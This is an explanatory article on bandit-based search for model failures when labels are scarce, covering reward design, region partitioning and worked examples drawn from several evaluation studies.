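# Using bandit algorithms to decide where to spend labels when searching for a model's failures

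## The problem of finding failures when labels are scarce

A machine-learning model that works well on most inputs still fails on some, and whoever tests it usually wants to know which ones. One way to look for them borrows from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies how to choose repeatedly between options whose rewards are unknown at the start. The tester splits a large collection of unlabeled inputs into groups, then uses a small number of labels (correct answers) one at a time, shifting towards the groups where the model makes mistakes.

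The *pool* is the fixed set of unlabelled inputs. The *oracle* is whatever supplies the true verdict on an input, which may be an expert, a crowd worker, an automatic checker, or another model acting as a judge. Each verdict, or label, takes money or time to obtain, so the tester can collect only a limited number of them, called the *label budget*, B. The *failure rate* of a group of inputs is the share on which the model fails, and the *base rate* is the failure rate of the whole pool. A tester who labels inputs at random finds failures at the base rate on average, so random labelling is the baseline that other search methods have to beat.

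### Why failures cost labels

Running the model over the pool gives a prediction for every input but doesn't show which predictions are wrong. In some applications, the errors come to light later. A cardholder eventually complains about a fraudulent charge, and the bank learns that its fraud detector missed it. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost; workshop paper 2011, expanded journal article 2015) contrasts this with a system that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If that system passes a hateful page as harmless, the firm running it will usually never find out.

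Their arithmetic shows how many inspections a random search can take. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains hate speech (the true share is lower) and that the classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless pages. Then one page in 20,000 (0.001 × 0.05) is hateful and missed by the classifier. A random search needs about 20,000 inspections to find one such page, and it also turns up about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier flagged by mistake. The number of labels needed is probably higher, since a reliable verdict on a page often takes more than one labeller.

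### Why confidence is a poor guide

Labelling only the inputs on which a model is least confident misses its *unknown unknowns*, which are inputs that it gets wrong with high confidence. Most classifiers attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each prediction, and when labels are scarce, an obvious strategy is to label the inputs with the lowest scores. Active learning, a set of techniques for choosing the most useful examples to label while training a model, mostly works this way. The errors found among these inputs are *known unknowns*, because their low scores had already marked them as doubtful and a careful operator could have sent them to a person anyway.

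The standard illustration comes from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016; published at AAAI 2017). A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using training images in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes in this data, so the classifier may well learn colour and ignore its other features, such as nose shape, whiskers and eye shape. If it does, it will label a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because a white animal is an easy case under a colour rule. The confidence score therefore gives no sign of the mistake. *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a model trained only on images of zebras, birds and trains labelled an airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

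Language models fail in much the same way. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studies familiar words that a document redefines. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answers incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. On synthetic questions with the definitions withheld, DeepSeek V4 Flash erred on 44% of questions about redefined common words and 15% of questions about words used in their usual meaning. GPT-6-astra erred on 36.5% and 4.2%, respectively.

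Wu and Xiao then checked whether DeepSeek V4 Flash's own signals could pick out its errors. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is a coin toss. On the redefined words, disagreement among ten repeated answers scored 0.56 and stated confidence 0.46. (A model drafted the answer keys and the questions are deliberately diagnostic, so the error rates say little about ordinary use. The gap between the kinds of word is the more useful result.)

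Other recent audits also found that stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a model is right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six frontier models questions about a folder of financial documents and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Sánchez concludes that the models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. In a separate quiz on reading charts, GPT-5.6-sol scored 97.1% and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3%, yet their average stated confidence was almost identical, at 97.9 and 97.8. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) covers a deployed language model that runs on the user's device. The model's stated confidence averages about 99% and hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.529 on factual questions and 0.519 on reasoning. Comparing five repeated answers worked clearly better for this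 model, so the weak result for repetition in Wu and Xiao's experiment seems specific to the kind of error.

Confidence is still somewhat useful. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) computed a confidence score from the probabilities that a model assigns to its output tokens. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the score reached an average AUROC of 0.806, which rose to 0.879 after supervised fine-tuning. They also found that reinforcement learning pushes models towards overconfidence. The reliability of confidence therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, and a tester who sees only outputs needs labels to measure it.

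Experiments on two-class problems typically count an error as an unknown unknown if the model's confidence was above 65%. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that a calibrated model, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, should be wrong on about 35% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 65%. Errors therefore show that a model is overconfident only when they occur more often than its confidence implies.

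### From a paid game to a bandit problem

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find the errors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error, with the most paid for errors the classifier made at full confidence. In an early version, workers found it easier to collect harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, but the firm wanted hateful pages that the classifier missed. The designers therefore split the task by type of error. In the final version, 27% of the submissions against the hate-speech classifier exposed an error. The usual procedure, a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores, found errors in 9% of pages. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were 25%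 and 16%.

The errors were also clustered, which mattered more for later work. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier only on pages from the game, and it reached fairly high accuracy on held-out pages, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, describe the 2015 article's finding as systematic error in a specific region of the classifier's feature space, or a "blind spot". The errors may look more clustered than they are, though, because players who found a trick that paid had every reason to repeat it.

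People can also invent failures that no search of a fixed pool could find. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis said that machines implicitly assume a closed world, limited to the data at hand, whereas people can think of cases that the data lack. But inventing failures is slow, and Han and colleagues consider it unrealistic for images.

Lakkaraju and colleagues kept the observation that errors cluster and gave the oracle a smaller job. It only labels inputs that an algorithm picks from an existing pool, and the algorithm treats the picking as a bandit problem. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and has a limited number of coins, so each coin is both a bet and a small piece of evidence about one machine. In the search for failures the vocabulary carries over as follows:

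- A *region* is one part of a division of the pool into groups that do not overlap. Seen as an option of the bandit, it is an *arm*.
- A *pull* means drawing one input from a region and labelling it.
- The *reward* is the number that the search receives after each label and tries to maximise in total. In the plainest version it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output.
- *Regret* is the reward lost compared with a policy that knows every region's expected reward.

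The search itself is a loop:

1. Divide the pool into regions of similar inputs.
2. Choose a region in the light of the labels bought so far.
3. Draw an input at random from that region.
4. Label it by asking the oracle for the true verdict.
5. Update the estimate for that region, take the input out of the pool, and go back to step 2 until the budget is gone.

Lakkaraju and colleagues supplied their own algorithm for the division and rule for the choice, but other methods also work in the loop. Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Each label the tester uses to learn which regions fail most (*exploration*) leaves one fewer to use where failures already seem frequent (*exploitation*), and a small budget provides too few labels for either.

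By 2026 an arm could also be a task for an AI agent. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) treat each test scenario as an arm and each complete run of it as a pull. They used 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to serve a simulated customer, and 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent. The agent and the simulated customer both behave differently from run to run, so one run is not enough to estimate a scenario's failure rate, the share of its runs that fail. In 24 of the 70 scenarios the agent never failed in any recorded run, so a tester who runs every scenario equally often would spend about a third of the runs on these. The loop barely changes, except that the scenarios already come as separate arms and the tester reruns a scenario instead of drawing a new input.

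### Two assumptions about where failures lie

A bandit search uses each label to choose which example to label next, which helps only if failures follow some pattern. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that failures are concentrated in certain parts of the pool rather than scattered at random, and that the available features can separate those parts from the rest.

The white dogs satisfy both conditions. The classifier gets them all wrong for the same reason, and nose shape together with colour distinguishes them from white cats. The classifier ignored nose shape, but the search can still use it as long as it is among the tester's features. If the tester had only colour, white dogs would share a region with white cats that the classifier gets right, and the failures would be harder to find. With no informative features, no learning algorithm could do better than blind search, as Lakkaraju and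 colleagues say.

Real failures cluster in some cases but not in others. Wu and Xiao's experiment is encouraging because errors clustered on redefined words, and a tester could presumably find many such questions by checking which terms a contract defines. Han and colleagues object, rightly it seems, that other unknown unknowns may be scattered across the pool, outside the regions the algorithm favours, and that the search would then miss them. A bandit search has no advantage over random sampling for finding scattered failures, and it may do worse if it has already settled on a few regions with many failures.

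### A pool with five regions

Suppose a tester has a pool of 10,000 inputs and a budget of B = 200 labels. The pool is already divided into five regions, A to E. The tester knows how large each region is but not how often the model fails there. The last two columns of the table give the average result of labeling 200 inputs chosen at random from the whole pool.

| Region | Inputs | Failure rate | Failures | Random labels | Failures found |
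|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 80 | 0.4 |
| B | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 60 | 0.6 |
| C | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 40 | 0.8 |
| D | 900 | 10% | 90 | 18 | 1.8 |
| E | 100 | 40% | 40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 2.2% | 220 | 200 | 4.4 |

The pool holds 220 failures, a base rate of 2.2%, so a random sample of 200 labels finds 4.4 of them on average. Regions D and E contain 130 of the failures but make up only a tenth of the pool, so on average 180 of the 200 labels go to other regions. Region E gets two labels on average, and about 44% of random samples find none of its 40 failures.

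With a reward of 1 per failure, a pull of region E initially yields 0.4 on average and a pull of region A yields 0.005. Each label given to region A while region E is still fresh therefore adds 0.395 to the regret. The tester doesn't know this at the outset. The first label in region E has a 60% chance of finding no failure, and region E would then look exactly like region A.

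## Choosing what counts as a useful find

In the example with five regions, region E is the best place for the next label if the reward is the number of failures found. A tester who cares more about severe failures, or about failures unlike those already found, might want to label elsewhere. A bandit search sends labels where the estimated reward per label is highest, so changing the reward can move most of the labels to another region even when the model and the pool stay the same.

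Regions D (900 inputs, 10% failures) and E (100 inputs, 40% failures) are enough to show this. Suppose the model's confidence is 98% on every input in D and 60% on every input in E. The calculations below treat both regions as fresh and use the true failure rates, which a real search would have to estimate.

### A point per failure, minus the cost of the label

Lakkaraju and colleagues give one point for each failure and subtract a charge for the label. For the input x labelled at step t, the reward is

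$$u(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \text{ is a failure}] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x_t)$$

The first term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and the tester picks the weight γ, also between 0 and 1. In the experiments, γ is 0.2 and every image has a labeling cost of 1, so the reward is 0.8 for a failure and −0.2 otherwise.

A region with failure rate p then has an expected reward of p − 0.2 per label, which is 0.2 for region E and −0.1 for region D. If the tester is going to use all B labels anyway, the deduction makes no difference. Every search loses the same total of 0.2 × B, so the order of the regions and the regret are the same as with plain counting, and region D's negative reward is no extra reason to avoid it. The deduction would matter to a tester who is free to stop early, since further labels are no longer worthwhile once no region seems to fail on more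 than 20% of its inputs.

The choice of γ, the weight given to labeling cost, also matters when some labels cost more than others. For text, Lakkaraju and colleagues set the cost by length, from 0 for the shortest text to 1 for the longest, and the cost of a label is known only after it is bought. Suppose that a classifier fails on 30% of long reviews, at an average cost of 0.9, and on 20% of short reviews, at an average cost of 0.1. With γ at 0.2, the long reviews are worth 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 per label and the short ones 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, so the labels go to the short reviews even though the classifier fails on them less often. With γ at 0.1, the values are 0.21 and 0.19, and the labels go to the long reviews. The tester therefore has to decide how many labels a failure is worth, and a value of γ copied from another experiment could easily be wrong.

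Lakkaraju and colleagues also suggest limiting the total cost instead of the number of labels. It then makes sense to compare failures per unit of cost, which is about 0.33 for the long reviews and 2 for the short ones.

Their set-up also weights failures by consequence, though crudely, by giving no credit for one kind of error. The search covers only inputs that the model confidently assigned to a *critical class*, the class for which false positives have serious consequences. In their experiment with cats and dogs, the critical class is "cat", so the search can earn a point for finding a dog that the model calls a cat, but it never considers cats that the model calls dogs.

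### Weighting failures by consequence

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use a finer scale. They give each of their airline scenarios an impact score I before the first run, using a fixed rule:

| Score | Kind of scenario |
|---|---|
| 5 | The task calls for an irreversible action |
| 4 | The task changes something and involves a payment or needs confirmation |
| 3 | The task changes something, with no payment or confirmation |
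| 1 | The task only looks up information |

The rule never gives a 2. The reward for run t of scenario i is

$$Y_{i,t} = I_i \cdot F_{i,t}$$

where F is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. The expected reward is therefore the impact score times the failure rate.

Suppose that region D consists of irreversible actions, with an impact score of 5 and a failure rate of 10%, and region E consists of lookups, with a score of 1 and a failure rate of 40%. A label is then worth 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 on average in region D and 1 × 0.40 = 0.4 in region E, so the search favours region D although the model fails there a quarter as often. A region with a score of 5 ranks above one with a score of 1 whenever its failure rate is more than a fifth as high. In a replay of recorded runs, ranking scenarios by impact times failure rate, instead of failure rate alone, raised the impact-weighted total after 50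 runs from 166 to 205.

If the rule had wrongly given region D an impact score of 3, each label there would be worth only 0.3 and the search would favour region E. More labels can correct a bad estimate of a failure rate, but they can't correct this mistake because the impact score stays fixed whatever the runs show. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong or incomplete score could lead the search to systematically under-sample scenarios with serious consequences. They add that a scenario with few runs and no observed failures is not necessarily safe.

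The rule can also misjudge individual failures, because the score depends on what the task calls for and not on what the agent did. Cancelling a booking by mistake during a lookup would earn 1 point, while wrongly refusing to make an irreversible change would earn 5, though the refusal may have done little harm. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that the fixed score can't measure the severity of a new failure from the record of the run, and they suggest a learned score as the next step.

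A judge model could grade each failure after the run, but judge models make mistakes. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested three frontier models as judges of how severe an agent's actions were. Each judge gave exactly the right grade more than 85% of the time. However, all three gave level 4 to every chain of actions that deserved level 6, because they graded the worst single action and missed that a later step had escalated it. A reward based on these grades would undervalue the failures that the weighting is meant to prioritize.

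Even a correct ranking of harms doesn't determine what score each should get. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that annotators may reliably agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, yet would likely disagree about how much worse. These differences can change which region a bandit favours, because it multiplies the scores by failure rates. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. With a top score of 5, region D beats region E if D's failure rate is above 8%, but with a top score of 24, a rate above 1.7% would be enough. It seems prudent to try several sets of weights on the same estimates and see whether the favoured region changes.

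### Covering the areas where the model fails

Bansal and Weld object to counting for a different reason. A tester who wants to understand a model's limitations learns little from the tenth failure of a kind already found, but the tenth still earns a full point. They make three objections:

1. Counting gives the same credit for a new kind of failure as for one that is almost indistinguishable from earlier finds.
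2. It gives the same credit to five failures from one corner of a blind spot as to five spread across it, although the second set shows how far the blind spot extends.
3. It gives the same credit to an extremely rare failure as to one in a crowded part of the pool, where many similar inputs could be affected.

A bandit worsens the first problem, because each find makes it more likely to search the same region again. Bansal and Weld looked at the first five failures that an optimal bandit policy found among the cat and dog images, and most were mackerel tabbies near a cage.

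Their alternative treats a known failure as an explanation of how the model behaves on similar inputs. If Q is the set of labelled inputs and S the set of failures among them, the total reward is

$$U(Q) = \sum_{x \in \text{pool}} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x, q)$$

Here c<sub>x</sub> is the model's confidence on input x, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and a known failure q. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and shrinks towards 0 with distance, so each failure covers only the inputs near it. For each input in the pool, only the most similar known failure counts, and the total is 0 if the search has found no failures. The sum runs over the whole pool, so a failure with many neighbours adds more to the total than an isolated one. Inputs on which the model is confident carry more weight.

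Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that any two inputs in the same region have a similarity of 0.5 and inputs in different regions have a similarity of 0. The first failure found in region E covers itself fully and the other 99 inputs by half, which is worth 0.6 × (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 30.3. The first failure in region D is worth 0.98 × (1 + 899 × 0.5) = 441.5. Multiplying by the failure rates gives the expected value of a label:

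| | Region D | Region E |
|---|---|---|
| Before any find in the region | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| After one find in the region | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The search would label inputs in region D until it found one failure, then do the same in region E. After that, neither region would be worth much, so the search would move to the rest of the pool. A search that simply counted failures would stay in region E. Real regions are less uniform, so a second failure far from the first would add more than it does here.

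The shrinking value of later finds is a general property of the formula. Let Δ(x | Q) be the reward gained by labelling x after the search has already labelled the set Q. Bansal and Weld prove that

$$\Delta(x \mid Q_1) \le \Delta(x \mid Q_2) \quad \text{whenever } Q_2 \subset Q_1$$

so the same input never gains more after a longer search than after a shorter one that it extends. The proof is short. If x is not a failure, it adds nothing in either case. If it is a failure, it helps another input only by being more similar to that input than every earlier find, and extra finds can only raise the similarity that it has to beat. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.

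Choosing the best possible set of labels is intractable, even for someone who knows where all the failures are. Because of the diminishing returns, though, a greedy method that picks the input that adds the most at each step works fairly well. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) cites the classical guarantee that this method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total if it uses the true gains. Someone running a real search has to guess which inputs are failures, so the guarantee no longer applies. Bansal and Weld note that any label may turn out to add nothing.

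Their practical algorithm handles the guessing as follows:

1. Give every input an initial probability φ of being a failure, using the model's confidence.
2. For each unlabelled input, multiply φ by the coverage that the input is expected to add.
3. Label the input with the highest product.
4. Update φ for all inputs in the same cluster, then return to step 2 until the budget is gone.

The update combines the initial guess φ₀ with the cluster's record:

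$$\phi = \frac{\lambda \phi_0 + \text{failures found in the cluster}}{\lambda + \text{labels used in the cluster}}$$

With λ = 2, three failures in four labels raise φ from an initial guess of 0.3 to (2 × 0.3 + 3) / (2 + 4) = 0.6. The algorithm still uses regions to learn where failures are likely, but it picks a particular input, whereas the bandit draws one at random. An alternative that started with the same φ for every input did worse on all four datasets in the experiment.

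Bansal and Weld had to rebuild those datasets because the code and data from the 2017 study had not been released. Each classifier had a deliberate gap in its training. They compared the greedy search with the bandit, with labelling the inputs the classifier was least confident about first, and with a greedy search given the location of every failure. The last column of the table shows the greedy search's coverage as a share of the coverage achieved when the failure locations were given.

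| Dataset | Task | Coverage gain over the bandit | Share of omniscient greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang04 | Is a sentence about a film subjective or objective? | 24% | 63% |
| Pang05 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 43% | 59% |
| McAuley15 | Is a book review positive or negative, after training on electronics reviews? | 42% | 74% |
| Kaggle13 | Is the animal a cat or a dog, after training without black cats? | 46% | 48% |

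Bansal and Weld describe the omniscient search as an upper bound, but it is also greedy and guaranteed to reach only 63% of the optimum. In the worst case, the shares of 48% and 74% would be about 31% and 46% of the best possible coverage.

The bandit also scored below the search that labelled the least confident inputs, even though Bansal and Weld had helped the bandit by letting it choose the most promising input within each region. They grant that this is unsurprising, because the bandit's designers built it to find as many failures as possible, and coverage is a different objective with rewards that shrink. The experiment shows that a tester who wants coverage should make it the search's objective, but not that the bandit is bad at the task it was designed for.

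Later tests cast doubt on the coverage search's advantage. Maurer and Bennette reran the search on the same four datasets, drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs and labelling 100 inputs in each. On all four, labelling the least confident inputs achieved more coverage than the coverage search, the opposite of the original result. They point out that the formula rewards failures *near* confidently classified inputs and doesn't require the failures themselves to be confident errors, so a search can score well by collecting many easy, low-confidence failures. This explains how the least-confident search can win, but not why it lost in the original experiment. The two studies used different sample sizes and, for images, different neural networks, and either might explain the difference.

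A follow-up, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020), also gives reason to doubt how much the bandit gets stuck. On three image datasets, the bandit, the coverage search and random sampling all spread their labels about equally widely. The bandit was even competitive on the coverage reward. However, the measure of spread counts every labelled input, not only the failures, so the failures may still have been near copies of one another.

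Coverage also depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Bansal and Weld compared images by their raw pixels, so two pictures of the same white dog against different backgrounds could count as quite different failures. A tester who can recognise types of failure could instead reward each new type. *ProbeLLM* (2026) does this for language models and also requires enough evidence of each type.

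### Rewarding errors that confidence does not predict

A calibrated classifier is wrong on about 30 of every 100 inputs to which it assigns 70% confidence. If each failure counts for one point, a tester who labels 100 such inputs and finds 30 failures scores 30 points but learns only that the confidence was accurate. Anyone using the classifier could have planned for those errors.

Maurer and Bennette therefore look for errors beyond that expected number. They measure the excess with a *standardised discovery ratio*, adapted from a statistic that compares deaths among patients with the number expected from their initial risk:

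$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{failures found}}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)}$$

The ratio divides the number of failures found by the number a calibrated model would have produced on the same inputs. Fifty labels in region E reveal 20 failures on average. The model's confidence there is 60%, so a calibrated model would also produce 20, and the ratio is 1. Fifty labels in region D reveal only 5 failures, but at 98% confidence a calibrated model would produce 1, so the ratio is 5. Region E therefore yields four times as many failures as region D, but its ratio is only a fifth as large.

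The ratio serves to evaluate a finished search. To guide the search, Maurer and Bennette use a reward borrowed from facility location, the problem of placing warehouses so that customers have one nearby:

$$W(Q) = \sum_{q \in S} \log\frac{1}{1 - c_q} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{pool}} \min_{q \in S} d(x, q)$$

The first term rewards each failure, with a larger reward if the model was confident. If the model were calibrated, a tester would expect to label 1/(1 − c) inputs at confidence c before finding an error, which is 50 inputs at 98% confidence and 2.5 at 60%. The logarithm reduces these to 3.91 and 0.92, so that the search doesn't use the whole budget on extremely rare errors. The second term subtracts the average distance d between each of the n inputs in the pool and its nearest known failure, which encourages the search to spread out.

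The search chooses the input with the highest expected reward. It estimates each input's chance of failure with a logistic regression on the model's confidence c and the input's features, and refits the regression after every label. It uses 1 − c as the estimate until it has seen at least one failure and one correct output. This version needs no regions, but a bandit could use the first term of the reward just as well.

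The first term is only partly effective, because it still rewards predictable errors. A label is worth 0.10 × 3.91 = 0.39 on average in region D and 0.40 × 0.92 = 0.37 in region E, so region D scores slightly higher. If the model failed on 9% of region D instead of 10%, region E would score higher, even though the model would still fail 4.5 times as often as its confidence implies in region D and only as often as expected in region E. A stricter reward would subtract the expected error rate directly, giving 1 − (1 − c) for a failure and −(1 − c) for a correct output. A label would then be worth 0.08 on average in region D and nothing in region E.

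Maurer and Bennette tested their search with the same samples and budget that they had used to check the coverage search. The results depended on where each model was overconfident:

- On the two sets of film sentences, the overconfidence was greatest just above the 65% threshold. All four searches (theirs, coverage, bandit and least confident) achieved similar ratios. Simply labelling the least confident inputs also tended to do at least as well on the facility-location reward itself.
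- On the book reviews and the animal images, the overconfidence was greatest at higher confidence levels, and their search typically had the highest ratio. On the animal images its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times those of the bandit and the least-confident search.

The advantage therefore appeared where overconfidence was hard to find by looking at doubtful inputs. The tester doesn't know in advance which of these situations applies.

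The older methods look worse in the 2020 follow-up. Bennette and colleagues first adjusted the classifiers to improve their calibration, then gave each search 50 labels. On two of the three datasets, the bandit, the coverage search, the least-confident search and random sampling all had ratios near 1, so they found errors at about the rate that the classifiers' confidence implied. On the third, a set of faces, all four had ratios of nearly 2, but even random sampling did this well because the classifier was so overconfident.

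Bennette and colleagues did better with a signal that requires no labels. They measured how much they had to alter each image's pixels before the classifier changed its prediction, then labelled the images that needed unusually small changes given the classifier's confidence. On the animal images, this search found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 labels and more than twice the expected rate after 50.

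A ratio above 1 from a targeted search doesn't prove that the model is overconfident in general. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 100 images, of which 30 are white dogs that it always gets wrong and 70 are cats that it always gets right. The model is perfectly calibrated across the 100 images. But a search that labels 20 of the white dogs finds 20 errors, when only 6 would be expected from the model's confidence, so the ratio is 3.3. The white dogs are still a useful discovery, but Bennette and colleagues show that a conclusion about the model's overall confidence needs a random sample.

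The value of this reward varies a great deal for current language models. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each one. It settled nine of 87 valid conjectures, although its average stated chance was 61.7%. The 78 failures were 2.3 times the roughly 33 implied by its forecasts. It failed on 40 of the 42 conjectures it rated at 50–59%, twice the predicted number, and on five of the eight it rated at 80–89%, about 3.6 times the predicted number. A bandit rewarded for the number of failures would therefore try the first group next, while one rewarded for the ratio of actual to predicted failures would try the second. However, the second group has only eight conjectures, and leaving an open problem unsolved is an unusual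 kind of failure.

Other models have less overconfidence to find. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five had worse confidence scores than a guesser who admits to guessing, but Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. For a model like that, the overall ratio is below 1, and a search for excess errors can succeed only if the model is overconfident in some smaller region.

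The table matches each purpose to a reward and shows which of the two example regions that reward favours. None of the four rewards suits a tester who mainly wants precise estimates of failure rates, because those also require labels in regions with few failures.

| Tester's purpose | Reward | Tester must supply | Region favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as many failures as possible | One point per failure, minus the cost of the label | A price for labels, if their costs differ | E |
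| Find the failures that would do the most harm | Impact score for each failure | A score for each region or scenario | D, if its score is 5 and E's is 1 |
| Learn where in the pool the model fails | Added coverage | A measure of similarity | D until the first find, then E |
| Learn where the model's confidence is misleading | Errors in excess of those the confidence predicts | A confidence score for each input | D |

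## Dividing the input space into regions

A good division makes failure rates differ between regions. The five-region example suits a bandit because failure rates range from 0.5% in region A to 40% in region E. If the tester had assigned the 10,000 inputs at random to five groups of the same sizes, every group would have roughly the base failure rate of 2.2%, and no choice between groups would beat random sampling.

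The tester has to divide the input space before the search starts, using only what is already known: the features of the inputs, the model's predictions and confidence, and perhaps other models' results. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury describe each airline scenario by 17 features, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date, all taken from the task definition. A feature based on the outcome of a run would leak that outcome into the search.

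In *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space*, Haddadnia, Chali and colleagues (2026) tested how much the division matters when searching a library of 5 million molecules for the 100 with the best simulated fit to a protein. They split the library into groups with k-means and treated each group as an arm. K-means is a standard clustering method that picks k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. When they replaced these groups with random ones of equal size and kept the bandit rule the same, the search found substantially fewer of the 100 molecules.

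The features behind the groups mattered too. Groups based on the internal representations of a chemistry language model beat groups based on standard physical and chemical descriptors, whatever the number of groups. (The same representations also fed the model that ranked molecules within a group, so the division may not deserve all the credit.)

### Descriptive Space Partitioning

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed *Descriptive Space Partitioning*, a failure-search method that gives every region a short description. They reason that if two inputs have similar features and the model gives them the same class with similar confidence, it probably uses the same logic for both. A failure on one therefore suggests that the model may also fail on the other.

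The method starts from a list of candidate patterns. A pattern is a set of conditions on features, such as "colour = white and nose = long", and it covers every input that meets all of them. An off-the-shelf algorithm such as Apriori, which lists the combinations of feature values that occur often in the data, can supply the candidates. Each pattern q then gets a cost with five terms:

$$g(q) = \big(\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_3 g_3 + \lambda_5 g_5\big) - \big(\lambda_2 g_2 + \lambda_4 g_4\big)$$

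| Term | What it measures | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| g<sub>1</sub> | Distance in features between the covered inputs and their own average | Raises it |
| g<sub>2</sub> | Distance in features between the covered inputs and the averages of all the other candidate patterns | Lowers it |
| g<sub>3</sub> | Distance in confidence between the covered inputs and their own average | Raises it |
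| g<sub>4</sub> | Distance in confidence between the covered inputs and the averages of all the other candidate patterns | Lowers it |
| g<sub>5</sub> | Number of conditions in the pattern | Raises it |

A pattern is therefore cheap if the inputs it covers resemble one another and differ from the rest. The last term favours short descriptions.

The task is now to choose patterns that together cover every input at the lowest total cost. This is the *weighted set cover* problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The method settles for a greedy choice. At each step it adds the pattern with the highest value of

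$$\frac{\text{number of covered inputs that no chosen pattern covers yet}}{g(q)}$$

and it stops when every input has a pattern. An input that meets several chosen patterns goes to the one with the closest average, so the regions don't overlap.

Suppose a classifier confidently labels 100 images "cat", of which 40 are white cats, 35 brown cats, 15 white dogs and 10 brown dogs. The cats have short noses and the dogs have long ones. With some invented costs, the candidates might look like this:

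| Pattern | Images covered | Cost | Images per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, short nose | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Brown, short nose | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| White | 55 | 11 | 5 |
| White, long nose | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Brown | 45 | 12 | 3.8 |
| Brown, long nose | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Long nose | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |

The greedy algorithm first picks "white, short nose". The pattern "white" then adds only 15 new images, or 1.4 per unit of cost, which is too few for it to be chosen. The next picks are "brown, short nose", "white, long nose" and "brown, long nose", for a total cost of 16. Choosing "white" and "brown" would also have covered all the images, but at a cost of 23. The method has separated the dogs from the cats without using any labels, and all 25 failures are in the two dog regions.

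Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a known guarantee that the greedy choice has a total cost at most about ln N times the lowest possible, where N is the number of inputs. This bound is loose, since ln N is 9.2 for a pool of 10,000. It also assumes positive costs, but two of the cost terms here are subtracted. Those two terms add up distances to every other candidate pattern, so they could easily outweigh the rest unless λ<sub>2</sub> and λ<sub>4</sub> are small. The greedy choice would then rank a pattern with a negative cost last, even though including it would lower the total cost.

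Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the inputs and searched for the weights that minimized the objective on that subset. This needs no labels, but a larger λ<sub>2</sub> lowers the objective however the inputs are divided, so a low objective is weak evidence that the regions are good.

The regions made sense on real images. In the experiment with cats and dogs, one region held white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs. The bandit used few labels on the white cats, which resembled the cats in the training data, and many on the dogs. Descriptions of the regions can also be useful after the search. If most failures match one pattern, a designer can switch the model off for inputs that match it.

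### Measuring a division

Lakkaraju and colleagues judged their regions by how unevenly the failures fell across them. If s<sub>r</sub> is the share of all failures that lie in region r, the *entropy* of the division is

$$H = -\sum_r s_r \log_2 s_r$$
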